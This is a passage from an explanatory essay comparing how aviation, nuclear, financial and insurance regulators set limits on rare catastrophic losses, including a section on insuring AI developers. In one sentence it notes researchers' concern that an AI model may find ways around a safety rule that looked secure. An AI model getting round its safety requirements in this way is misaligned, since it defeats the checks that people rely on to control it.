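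A limit can also be steeper than its stated slope. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1977 British proposal for buildings and bridges in which the acceptable chance of collapse was inversely proportional to the number of people at risk, a slope of −1. The proposal then multiplied the result by a "social criterion" factor, which was 100 times stricter for dams and places of assembly than for bridges. Because the stricter factors mostly applied to structures that hold more people, the combined rule was much steeper than −1.

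Bowen, another British writer whose work they review, argued in 1975 against setting a stricter frequency limit for major disasters, because designers would struggle to demonstrate compliance or even achieve it. Bowen would have kept the ordinary limit and demanded about 99% confidence that the plant met it. This is a reasonable answer to uncertainty about the calculation, but it doesn't address the view that a disaster on that scale should be rarer even when the calculation is right.

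Even a limit on the total risk from each plant does not limit the risk from the whole industry, because the number of plants can grow. In the late 1970s, G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority started with the industry total. He suggested that the risk of immediate death from all British reactors should be roughly comparable to the risk from meteorites, assumed that there would be 100 reactors, and allowed each one-hundredth of the total. Keeping the same total with 200 reactors would have meant halving the limit for each.

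### The rules in force

**Aviation.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts *failure conditions*, such as the loss of all flight controls, by the severity of their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large aircraft, gives a ceiling for each grade:

| Grade | Typical effect on people aboard | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
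| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure applies to each failure condition separately, though people often quote it as a target for the whole aircraft. British regulators derived it while certifying Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed 10% of them to faults in the aircraft's systems, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all system faults together. Because checking every hazard against a combined total proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours.

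Cox and Baybutt's objection applies here too. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every ceiling and still reach three times the intended total. Even with 100 conditions, if each occurred as often as its ceiling allows, a model of aircraft that flew 100 million hours over its life would have about ten crashes from system faults. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed with both these numbers and the qualitative rules have had an acceptable record. The ceilings also stop getting stricter at two deaths, so a crash that kills two people has the same ceiling as one that kills 400.

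The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a stricter scheme than the one it adopted. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, its advisory committee proposed two numbers for each kind of risk in 1980, an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths from accidents, the limit was 10 and the goal was under 2 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. The committee also gave slightly more weight to accidents that cause many early deaths.

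The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 sets goals rather than limits, and the NRC later told its staff to say so in the policy. One goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death from other causes. Accidents kill about five in 10,000 Americans a year, so this allows an added yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. Both goals concern the risk to an average person near the plant, so they are no stricter for a reactor with 100,000 neighbours than for one with 100. In day-to-day decisions the NRC uses simpler benchmarks that do get stricter with severity: about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation.

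The United Kingdom's Health and Safety Executive regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The regulator sets only this single point and doesn't specify a slope. A line through it with a slope of −1 would allow accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years.

**The Netherlands.** The 10^−3/*N*² line used above comes from Dutch practice for hazardous sites. At 50 deaths, it allows one accident in 2.5 million years, 500 times stricter than the British figure. But Dutch authorities have used the line as a benchmark and could approve a site that exceeded it if they gave reasons. The binding limit is on individual risk, which must not exceed a one-in-a-million chance of death per year at the location of a home. Since 2024, a new planning law has put less weight on the curve and more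 on mapped zones around hazardous sites where fire, explosion or toxic gas could harm people indoors.

### How designers argue that they comply

No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so designers calculate the frequency of a rare accident from the frequencies of more common failures. This method is called *probabilistic risk assessment*. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study in the United States was the first to apply it systematically to nuclear plants (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

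A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. For example, a reactor might have two backup cooling pumps, either of which can cool the fuel alone. A pump fails if its motor fails (6 times in 10,000 demands) or its valve sticks (4 times in 10,000). Either cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities and finds that each pump fails about once in 1,000 demands. The reactor loses backup cooling only if both pumps fail. If those failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets about once in a million demands.

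An *event tree* works forwards from an initial failure. If a main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup fails once in every million times it is needed, the fuel melts about once in a billion years. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, a large release of radioactivity happens about once in 10 billion years. Real assessments follow thousands of such paths to estimate the frequency of core damage, then of a release, and then the harm to the public.

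Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pumps fail independently, which is the weak point of the calculation. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both pumps. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If 5% of those failures have a shared cause, both pumps fail together once in 20,000 demands, and independent failures add almost nothing to that rate. Changing this one assumption about the pumps raises the estimated frequency of a core melt from once in a billion years to once in 20 million years.

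Adding a third identical pump would hardly reduce the risk. If the pumps failed only independently, the chance of losing all three would fall to one in a billion, but a shared cause would still disable them all once in 20,000 demands. Designers can reduce the risk more by using different kinds of backup and keeping them apart, so that a single fire, flood or error is less likely to affect them all.

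Regulators limit how much reliability designers can claim for backups. Under the Canadian proposal, designers had to assume that a safety system would be out of action at least once in 1,000 demands, however good they thought it was. In the example, the lowest failure rate they could claim for the two pumps together was therefore 1 in 1,000. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic.

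Hidden failures need their own rule because an aircraft whose backup has failed unnoticed is one fault away from a crash. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a regulation in force since September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit catastrophic combinations of two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. In the simplest case under the guidance, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the main system may fail no more than about once per million flight hours. A backup that fails once per 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours to keep that chance within 1 in 1,000.

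Some causes never get into the calculation. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If the warning is clear and the workload reasonable, the analyst may assume that the crew does the right thing. A calculated one in a billion therefore covers the equipment, on the assumption that the people respond as planned. (How well calculated frequencies have matched the accident record is a matter for the discussion of unprecedented disasters.)

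### Why regulators add fixed requirements

Because of these weaknesses, regulators rarely accept a calculated frequency alone. They also set pass-or-fail requirements that a design must meet however unlikely the event. For a nuclear plant, the regulator lists *design-basis accidents*, such as the break of a major cooling pipe, and the designer must show that the plant would survive each one even if the most important piece of safety equipment failed at the same time.

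Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, compared five industries in December 2025 and found both kinds of requirement in each.

| Industry | Fixed element | Calculated element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Survive listed accidents under pessimistic assumptions | Frequency of core damage, release and public harm |
| Aviation | Still climb after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Likelihood and severity of each hazard |
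| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses, largely ignoring likelihood | Simulated losses in dollars |
| Finance | Stress tests against a set scenario, such as a severe recession | Size of loss at a stated probability |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Estimates for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

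The balance between the two approaches varies widely. Banks rely mostly on calculation and use stress tests as a backstop. The Navy's submarine programme does not certify a boat on calculated probabilities, because nobody can verify them. The cybersecurity entry is the weakest of the five, since a severity score ranks problems but does not oblige anyone to fix them. The comparison shows only that these industries mix the two approaches, not how much of their safety comes from the mixture.

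The stronger argument for combining fixed requirements with probability limits is that each covers some of what the other misses. A list of design-basis accidents includes only those that someone thought of. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that traditional analysis had struggled to foresee. Fault and event trees handle such combinations much better, but they depend on failure rates and assumptions about independence. A fixed requirement still protects people when those are wrong. The FAA applies this reasoning to its own ceiling and does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

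Containment buildings have a similar justification. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that fuel would melt far less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can defeat several safeguards at once. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release *assuming* the fuel had already melted. An operator could not meet that limit by claiming that melting was practically impossible.

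According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the newest US framework for licensing reactors still combines a dose limit for design-basis accidents with broader measures of risk for other events. The limit is 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site, roughly a tenth of a lethal dose.

Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for advanced AI, and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Fixed requirements do not achieve that in any of the five industries. A reactor that meets the requirements for every listed accident can still have an unlisted one. Touzet and colleagues also explain that such requirements are hard to write for current AI systems, because developers cannot draw up a complete and stable list of accidents for a system that people use for almost anything, and a model may find ways around a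 rule that looked secure. They call for more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, which implies that developers cannot meet this kind of requirement yet.

### The objection that ceilings ignore cost

An economist would object that a ceiling can require very expensive improvements at a plant above it, but not even inexpensive ones at a plant below it. Imagine a plant where an accident killing 100 people has a frequency of 2 in 10 million years, twice the 10^−3/*N*² limit. Applied literally, the ceiling would require the plant to halve that frequency, even if doing so cost $50 million and prevented an average of 0.0005 deaths over 50 years, which is $100 billion per death prevented. At a second plant, a ten-death accident has a frequency of 9 in a million years, just under its limit. A $1,000 alarm would halve that frequency, at about $440,000 per death prevented over the same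 period, but the ceiling would not require it.

Strict ceilings can also shift risk to other technologies. Griesmeyer and Okrent warn that expensive safety rules for one technology may lead a country to choose another that does more harm. The NRC's advisory committee had an estimate that coal plant pollution kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and its proposed upper limit for delayed deaths from reactor accidents was 10. If a much lower limit had made reactors too expensive and utilities had built coal plants instead, more people might have died.

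Engineers usually reply that an operator who meets the ceiling must still reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means making each improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The operator of the second plant would have to buy the alarm. This is close to cost-benefit analysis, but it favours safety, because operators must make even improvements that cost somewhat more than their benefits are worth. The 1980 NRC proposal included a similar test, under which operators would have had to keep making improvements that cost up to $1 million per delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death.

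The reply deals with the cheap alarm but not with the $50 million. In that case, a regulator can set the limit high enough that few sites exceed it, or make it less than binding. British regulators set theirs high, at once in 5,000 years, and rely mostly on the test of reasonable practicability. The Dutch benchmark is much stricter, but officials may set it aside for good reasons. Cost therefore still affects the decision in both countries, and the limit mainly determines who has to justify what.

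A "reasonable" standard has its own drawback, since operators cannot be sure in advance what a regulator will accept. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation protection rules while keeping the dose limits. The agency said that an expectation separate from the limits can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that designers of new reactors were trying to hit a moving target when they decided how much shielding to install. The proposal would leave the accident goals unchanged, but it would remove an open-ended duty to reduce doses below the limits. Engineers cite that duty when economists say that ceilings ignore cost.

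## The case for reserves: capital, insurance and who pays for the largest losses

Insurers and bank supervisors assume that rare losses will happen. A chemical plant can meet every limit on how often it may explode and still explode, and someone then has to pay to rebuild the damaged houses. Whether an insurer can pay depends less on the average loss than on how far losses in a bad year can exceed it. Premiums cover the average, and the excess has to come from *capital*, the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before policyholders or depositors lose anything.

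Reserves help people after prevention has failed, which a limit on how often harm may occur cannot do. But they do nothing for people who have died, and an insurer that underestimates the losses in a bad year will run out of money just when its customers need it.

### When pooling works and when it fails

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100 claim during the year. Claims cost $10,000 a year on average. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average, is about $1,000, and an insurer with $13,000 to pay claims would run short less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the customers live in one valley, where a flood would trigger every policy at once. Claims still average $10,000 a year, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million.

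These policies have the same expected loss in both cases but different prices. Investors who put capital at risk want a higher return than safe bonds pay, say 8% a year more. An insurer that keeps $13,000 available for the independent policies can charge about $1.02 for each. It would have to charge about $8.30 for each policy in the valley to be able to pay every claim there. This helps explain why people often can't buy disaster cover for close to their expected loss. It doesn't refute the case for a single measure, because an economist can count the cost of capital as one more cost.

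Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes, and even slight dependence between policies makes total losses much more variable. Suppose that in nine years out of ten about 0.67% of the policies lead to a claim, and in the other year 4% do. The long-run rate is still 1%, and the correlation between any two policies is only about 0.01, where 1 would mean that they always claim together. But the standard deviation rises from $1,000 to $10,000, and the bad year costs $40,000. Selling a million policies would make the luck of individual customers almost irrelevant, but the bad year would still cost four times the average.

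Insurers protect themselves against the largest losses partly by buying *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer that covers hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan can pool those risks, because neither event makes the other more likely. Pooling doesn't work for a pandemic or a financial crisis that hits all its customers at once. Engineers call the equivalent problem common-cause failure.

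### Measuring a bad year

To decide how much capital a bank needs, a supervisor has to choose a measure of how much the bank could lose in a year or a fortnight. The most widely used is *value at risk*, the loss that the bank has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. At 99%, value at risk marks the point where the worst 1% of cases begin, and losses beyond that point can be any size. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019), a short guide to its rules for banks, calls it a measure of the "worst expected loss", which is easy to misread as a maximum.

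Suppose a bank makes a single loan with a 0.9% chance of losing $1,000. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because it has a 99.1% chance of losing nothing. The value at risk would still be zero if the possible loss were $1 billion.

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. For this loan, the worst 1% of cases consist of 0.9% in which the bank loses $1,000 and 0.1% in which it loses nothing, so the 99% expected shortfall is $900. (The Basel guide defines it as the average of the losses that exceed the value at risk. That gives the same answer when losses vary smoothly, but it would give $1,000 for this loan.)

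If the bank makes two such independent loans, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%. That is above 1%, so the value at risk rises to $1,000, although each loan alone has a value at risk of zero. The table compares two ways of lending the same $2,000.

| | One loan of $2,000 | Two independent loans of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $18 | $18 |
| Chance of losing anything | 0.9% | 1.8% |
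| Chance of losing $2,000 | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| 99% value at risk | $0 | $1,000 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $1,800 | $1,008 |

Splitting the money makes a total loss about 110 times less likely, but a bank that held capital equal to its value at risk would need more capital after the split. Expected shortfall correctly falls, by almost half. The expected shortfall of combined risks is at most the sum of their separate shortfalls, so a bank that held capital equal to expected shortfall would never need more because it combined them.

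The more serious problem with value at risk is that it encourages firms to risk rare, enormous losses. A trader can collect a fee for covering losses that have a 0.9% chance of happening. Because that chance is below 1%, the position's 99% value at risk is zero or even a small gain. If the firm's capital depends on this measure, the trader can earn the fee while the firm holds little or no capital against the losses.

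### Why the Basel Committee changed its measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards for banks around the world but cannot legally enforce them. From 1996, its standards let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading. The calculation was based on 99% value at risk over ten days, the loss a bank expected to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. That capital was too small in the 2008 financial crisis.

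The Basel Committee replaced value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) explains that value at risk did not capture tail risk and had given banks an incentive to take on that risk.

Expected shortfall is a better measure than value at risk, and setting it at 97.5% rather than 99% keeps the two almost equal when losses follow a bell curve. The 99% value at risk is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34, so a bank with thin-tailed losses needs hardly any more capital after the switch. If the tail is fat, and the chance of exceeding a given loss falls to a quarter each time the loss doubles, expected shortfall is about 26% higher than value at risk. The extra capital is therefore required mainly of banks with fat-tailed losses.

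If the chance of exceeding a given loss only halves each time that loss doubles, expected loss and expected shortfall are both infinite unless losses are capped. Value at risk stays finite only because it does not count the size of losses beyond its cut-off.

The Committee made several other changes along with the new measure. Banks had estimated value at risk from fairly recent prices, so the capital requirement was low after calm years and rose during a crisis. The new rules base the requirement on a period of severe market stress. The old rules had also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, which proved false when buyers disappeared. The Committee now sorts assets by how long they would take to sell or hedge under stress, with periods of up to a year in the 2013 proposal. If daily price changes are independent, a typical loss over 250 trading days, about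 a year, is five times as large as over ten. The Committee also limited how much banks could lower their requirements for diversification, since its benefits can vanish in a crisis, and stopped letting them use their own models for securitised loans. In 2019 it estimated that the changes together would raise capital requirements for trading by 22% on average.

Expected shortfall is harder than value at risk to check against actual losses. Over 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate 99% value at risk should lose more than that amount on two or three days, and a supervisor can count them. To check a 97.5% expected shortfall over the same period, the supervisor has about six bad days to work with and must compare their average loss with the forecast. One very large loss can dominate that average. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no scoring rule for expected shortfall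 alone reliably gives the most accurate forecaster the best score, as some rules do for value at risk. Later work found rules that do this when the two measures are scored together. The Basel rules set capital by expected shortfall but still test a bank's model by counting the days on which losses exceeded its value at risk. A model can therefore pass the test even if its estimates of the size of the worst losses are badly wrong.

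### Slow adoption

The new standard was due in January 2023, but the Basel Committee (2025) reported that only about 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions had the revised trading rules in force at the end of September 2025. About 80% had adopted its revised rules on loans by then. In March 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or soon would. This figure covers all the outstanding reforms, not just the trading rules, and includes members that had only promised to implement them.

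The United States still uses value at risk. US regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace it with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote by the end of the month.

Europe has been waiting for US standards. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes a plan to apply the trading rules from January 2027 with a "multiplier" that offsets the extra capital for three years. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* calls the plan a delay, which it effectively is for any bank whose requirement would have risen. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to veto it. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority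 (PRA) plans to introduce most of its rules in January 2027 and those for banks' own models a year later.

Each authority says it wants to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage. Holding capital against a rare loss costs money every year, and the benefit may not appear for decades, so a country that requires it first pays without any visible return.

Few trading desks may ever calculate expected shortfall to determine their capital requirements. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that risk managers expected the latest reforms to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly. Most desks will use a standard formula instead. The Committee set that formula's requirements with expected shortfall in mind, so the measure still affects these desks indirectly, but nobody recalculates it for each bank's actual positions.

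### The 1-in-200 year

Solvency II, the EU rulebook in force since 2016, requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. This is a 99.5% value at risk over one year. The EU still uses value at risk for insurers, although the Basel Committee abandoned it for bank trading. Switzerland instead uses a 99% expected shortfall for insurers.

An insurer that held exactly the minimum capital would have about an 18% chance of losses exceeding that capital in at least one year over 40 years. Most hold considerably more. The greater weakness is that the requirement doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the 1-in-200-year cut-off. Two insurers may both have €100 million of losses at the cut-off, but in a worse year one might lose €110 million and the other €1 billion. Both need the same capital, although the second insurer's customers would lose far more if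 it failed.

Solvency II must also account for correlation between losses. Suppose an insurer needs €100 million against falls in financial markets and another €100 million against property and accident claims. It would need €200 million if both losses always came together, and about €141 million if they were unrelated. The EU's standard formula assumes a correlation of 0.25, which gives about €158 million. The €42 million saving from the €200 million total depends on a judgment about how often large market losses coincide with large claims, and there are bound to be few data on years when both were extreme.

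### Catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew

An insurer can't find its 1-in-200 loss by looking up the last 200 years of claims, because the records don't go back that far and the houses it now insures weren't there. Until the 1990s, most US property insurers set hurricane rates from averages of the previous few decades. Those decades had been fairly quiet in Florida, while developers were putting up many expensive buildings along the coast.

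Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion at 1992 prices. Around ten insurers failed. Within hours of landfall, a small modelling company, AIR, had estimated that insurers' losses could exceed $13 billion, when many in the industry expected a fraction of that. After Andrew, insurers and reinsurers widely adopted models like AIR's.

A hurricane catastrophe model generates thousands of artificial years of storms, with tracks and strengths consistent with the historical record and the physics of hurricanes. For each storm, it calculates the wind speed at every insured building, the damage that wind would do to a building of that age and construction, and what the insurer would owe after deductibles and policy limits. If the model produces 10,000 years and the analyst ranks them by total claims, the 50th worst year gives the 1-in-200 loss, and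 the average of the worst 100 gives the 99% expected shortfall. Plotting how often annual claims reach or exceed each amount gives the equivalent of an F-N curve, with money in place of deaths.

Simulating 10,000 years of storms is much better than averaging thirty years of claims, because the model counts today's buildings and includes storms that could have happened but didn't. It also accounts for losses that occur together, since one simulated storm hits all the houses in its path. But the simulated years contain only what the modellers put in. When Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans in 2005, the flood added losses that the standard models had largely left out. The 10,000 years can also make the evidence seem more extensive than it is, because they all come from a model fitted to about a century of observations.

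### When the firm cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the responsible party wants to avoid the loss. *Limited liability* weakens that motive, because shareholders can lose only what they invested and the company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Service B from the opening example has an expected loss of $1 a case, all of it from rare $10 million disasters, and the firm that runs it has $5 million. After a disaster the firm pays $5 million and closes, and the victims bear the other $5 million, so the firm's own expected loss is only $0.50 a case. A safeguard that prevented the disasters for $0.75 a case would be worth buying for society, but not for the shareholders, unless they expected enough future profit to make the firm's survival valuable to them. The firm can therefore calculate its risks correctly and still choose the more dangerous option. As the possible disaster grows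 relative to the firm's assets, the firm has reason to prevent a smaller share of the loss.

A government can respond by requiring insurance for the full $10 million. If the insurer can check for the safeguard, it will charge about $1 a case without it and almost nothing with it, so the firm saves money by installing it. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the firm has even less reason to be careful. The insurer and its reinsurer are also companies with limited liability, so if a loss is large enough to exhaust their funds, the victims or the state bear the rest.

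The United States decided in advance who would pay for a large nuclear accident. Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover anything close to the worst accident experts could imagine, and utilities would not build reactors without cover, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability. Today each operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, in yearly instalments, for a total of roughly $16 billion across about 95 reactors. Above that, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do.

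Because utilities share the cost of a large accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. The liability cap weakens this incentive, because no operator pays a premium for losses above $16 billion. Critics call this a hidden subsidy. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, so no accident in the United States has yet tested the upper layers of insurance.

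Losses from Fukushima went far beyond such figures. Japanese law put no cap on the liability of TEPCO, the plant's owner, but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover, about $1.5 billion at the time. In 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The bill exceeded what TEPCO owned, so its unlimited liability made little difference, and the state took majority control of the company in 2012.

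Governments also step in when insurers withdraw. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many US insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. A 2002 law required them to offer the cover and committed the federal government to paying most of the losses from a very large attack. Insurers have since questioned whether to cover losses from AI.

### Insuring AI

AI developers want more insurance than they can buy. Specialist insurers think the largest developers could be accumulating legal liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers it. In October 2025, The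 Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at about $300 million. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", as National Law Review notes, and warned of large uninsured losses. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of before selling shares, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because Anthropic buys insurance and has good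 reason to know what is available.

Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another excludes only defamation and similar claims, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026.

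Filing an exclusion gives an insurer permission to use it, but few have done so yet, according to Bloomberg Law. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that the insurer AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk still falls under policies that don't mention AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. A customer with a silent policy may well be covered, but the insurer has probably charged nothing for the risk and holds no capital against it.

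Insurers worry more about many simultaneous claims than about one large claim. An Aon executive quoted in *The coverage gap* said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But so many businesses depend on the same few developers that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Capital rules could easily miss the risk of many policyholders claiming at once. Suppose an insurer sells $50 million of AI cover to each of 200 companies that all use the same model. Each company has a 0.4% chance a year of a claim from its own mistakes, and there is a further 0.1% chance a year that the model fails and all 200 claim together. The expected loss is $50 million a year, which looks manageable. The 1-in-200-year loss is $200 million, or four claims. A model failure would cost $10 billion, but because it happens only once in 1,000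 years, a 1-in-200 standard would not make the insurer hold any extra capital for it. The 99.5% expected shortfall is about $2.2 billion, which does reflect the risk of a model failure, but that much capital would cover less than a quarter of the resulting claims.

In practice nobody knows the 0.1% probability. Catastrophe modellers have a century of hurricane records, while AI insurers mostly test how often a model makes errors in simulations. Insurers can use these tests to help price one customer's mistakes, but they learn much less about how often every customer would have the same problem on the same day, which determines most of the capital they need to hold.

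The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, wrote a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage and cost the economy trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and describe them as part of a campaign to sell new insurance products. A company that sells AI insurance gains from such estimates, and no comparable event exists to check them against.

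The sceptics also have a precedent. Insurers once covered cyberattacks silently, then excluded them, and eventually built a separate market for them, as National Law Review points out. AI cover may be at an early point on the same path. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, argues that exclusions would be a step backwards and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. (Brokers earn their living by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest too.)

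The precedent is most convincing for ordinary claims, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy or defames a small business. Insurers will see many of these, learn what they cost and set a price. It is less convincing for the shared failure, because a larger market does not make losses from a shared fault easier to pool, just as a million customers in the insurance example could not remove the bad tenth year. Whether the alarm is overblown therefore depends on which kind of loss people have in mind, and much of the argument does not distinguish between the two.

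Even limited insurance may make AI somewhat safer, because an insurer that will pay for mistakes has a reason to inspect the system first. But the policies have gaps where the danger is hardest to judge. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion could apply to most of the AI that companies now buy.

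If private cover runs out, the developers themselves are next in line to pay. Their market value is a poor reserve because it depends on people continuing to buy AI. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion when it sold its shares, which is more than ten times a $100 billion bill, but a catastrophe that made people stop buying AI would destroy that value just as the claims arrived.

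Some in the industry have therefore called for a government backstop. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares AI with nuclear power, where the state sometimes acts as the reinsurer of last resort, and doubts that the arrangement would transfer easily to AI. Governments had reason to underwrite vaccines and energy because the public benefits broadly from both. Tran questions whether taxpayers should carry the risk of private AI products without a clear public benefit. A reactor accident also has an identifiable site and operator, but when a business in one country builds a medical chatbot on a model from another, courts may disagree about who is responsible or whose law applies.

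A backstop would also bring back the problem of limited liability. If the state promises to pay for all losses above a certain amount, developers have less reason to prevent the largest disasters. Charging them for the promise would help, as the pooled payments do for nuclear operators, but somebody would have to set the price without a record of past losses.

No arrangement of premiums and backstops would work for the very worst outcomes. Bloomberg Law observes that insurance might hardly matter if AI caused harm on the scale of a civilisation. A reserve can move a loss from the victims to an insurer, then to the world's reinsurers, and then to taxpayers, but each step depends on someone outside the disaster who can still pay.

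## The case for precaution against irreversible ruin, and the case against it

Some writers argue that society should refuse any risk of a loss so severe that nobody would be left to draw on a reserve, whatever the possible gain. They usually appeal to the *precautionary principle*, a name that covers rules of very different strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known wordings. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Most economists could accept that rule. Participants at the Wingspread conference of 1998 called for precautions whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, without setting a minimum severity or mentioning cost.

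In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a rule that is stricter than the Rio wording but applies to far fewer cases. If an action might cause severe harm worldwide, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule applies only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For smaller or local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

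### Why small risks of ruin add up

If a society's yearly risk of ruin never falls below some fixed level above zero, ruin is eventually certain. At a risk of 1% a year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it has a 99% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

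Taleb and colleagues think people miss how small risks of ruin accumulate because they judge each risk as a one-off. If a 1 in 10,000 risk was reasonable last time, the same reasoning makes it reasonable next time, so a society never stops taking such risks.

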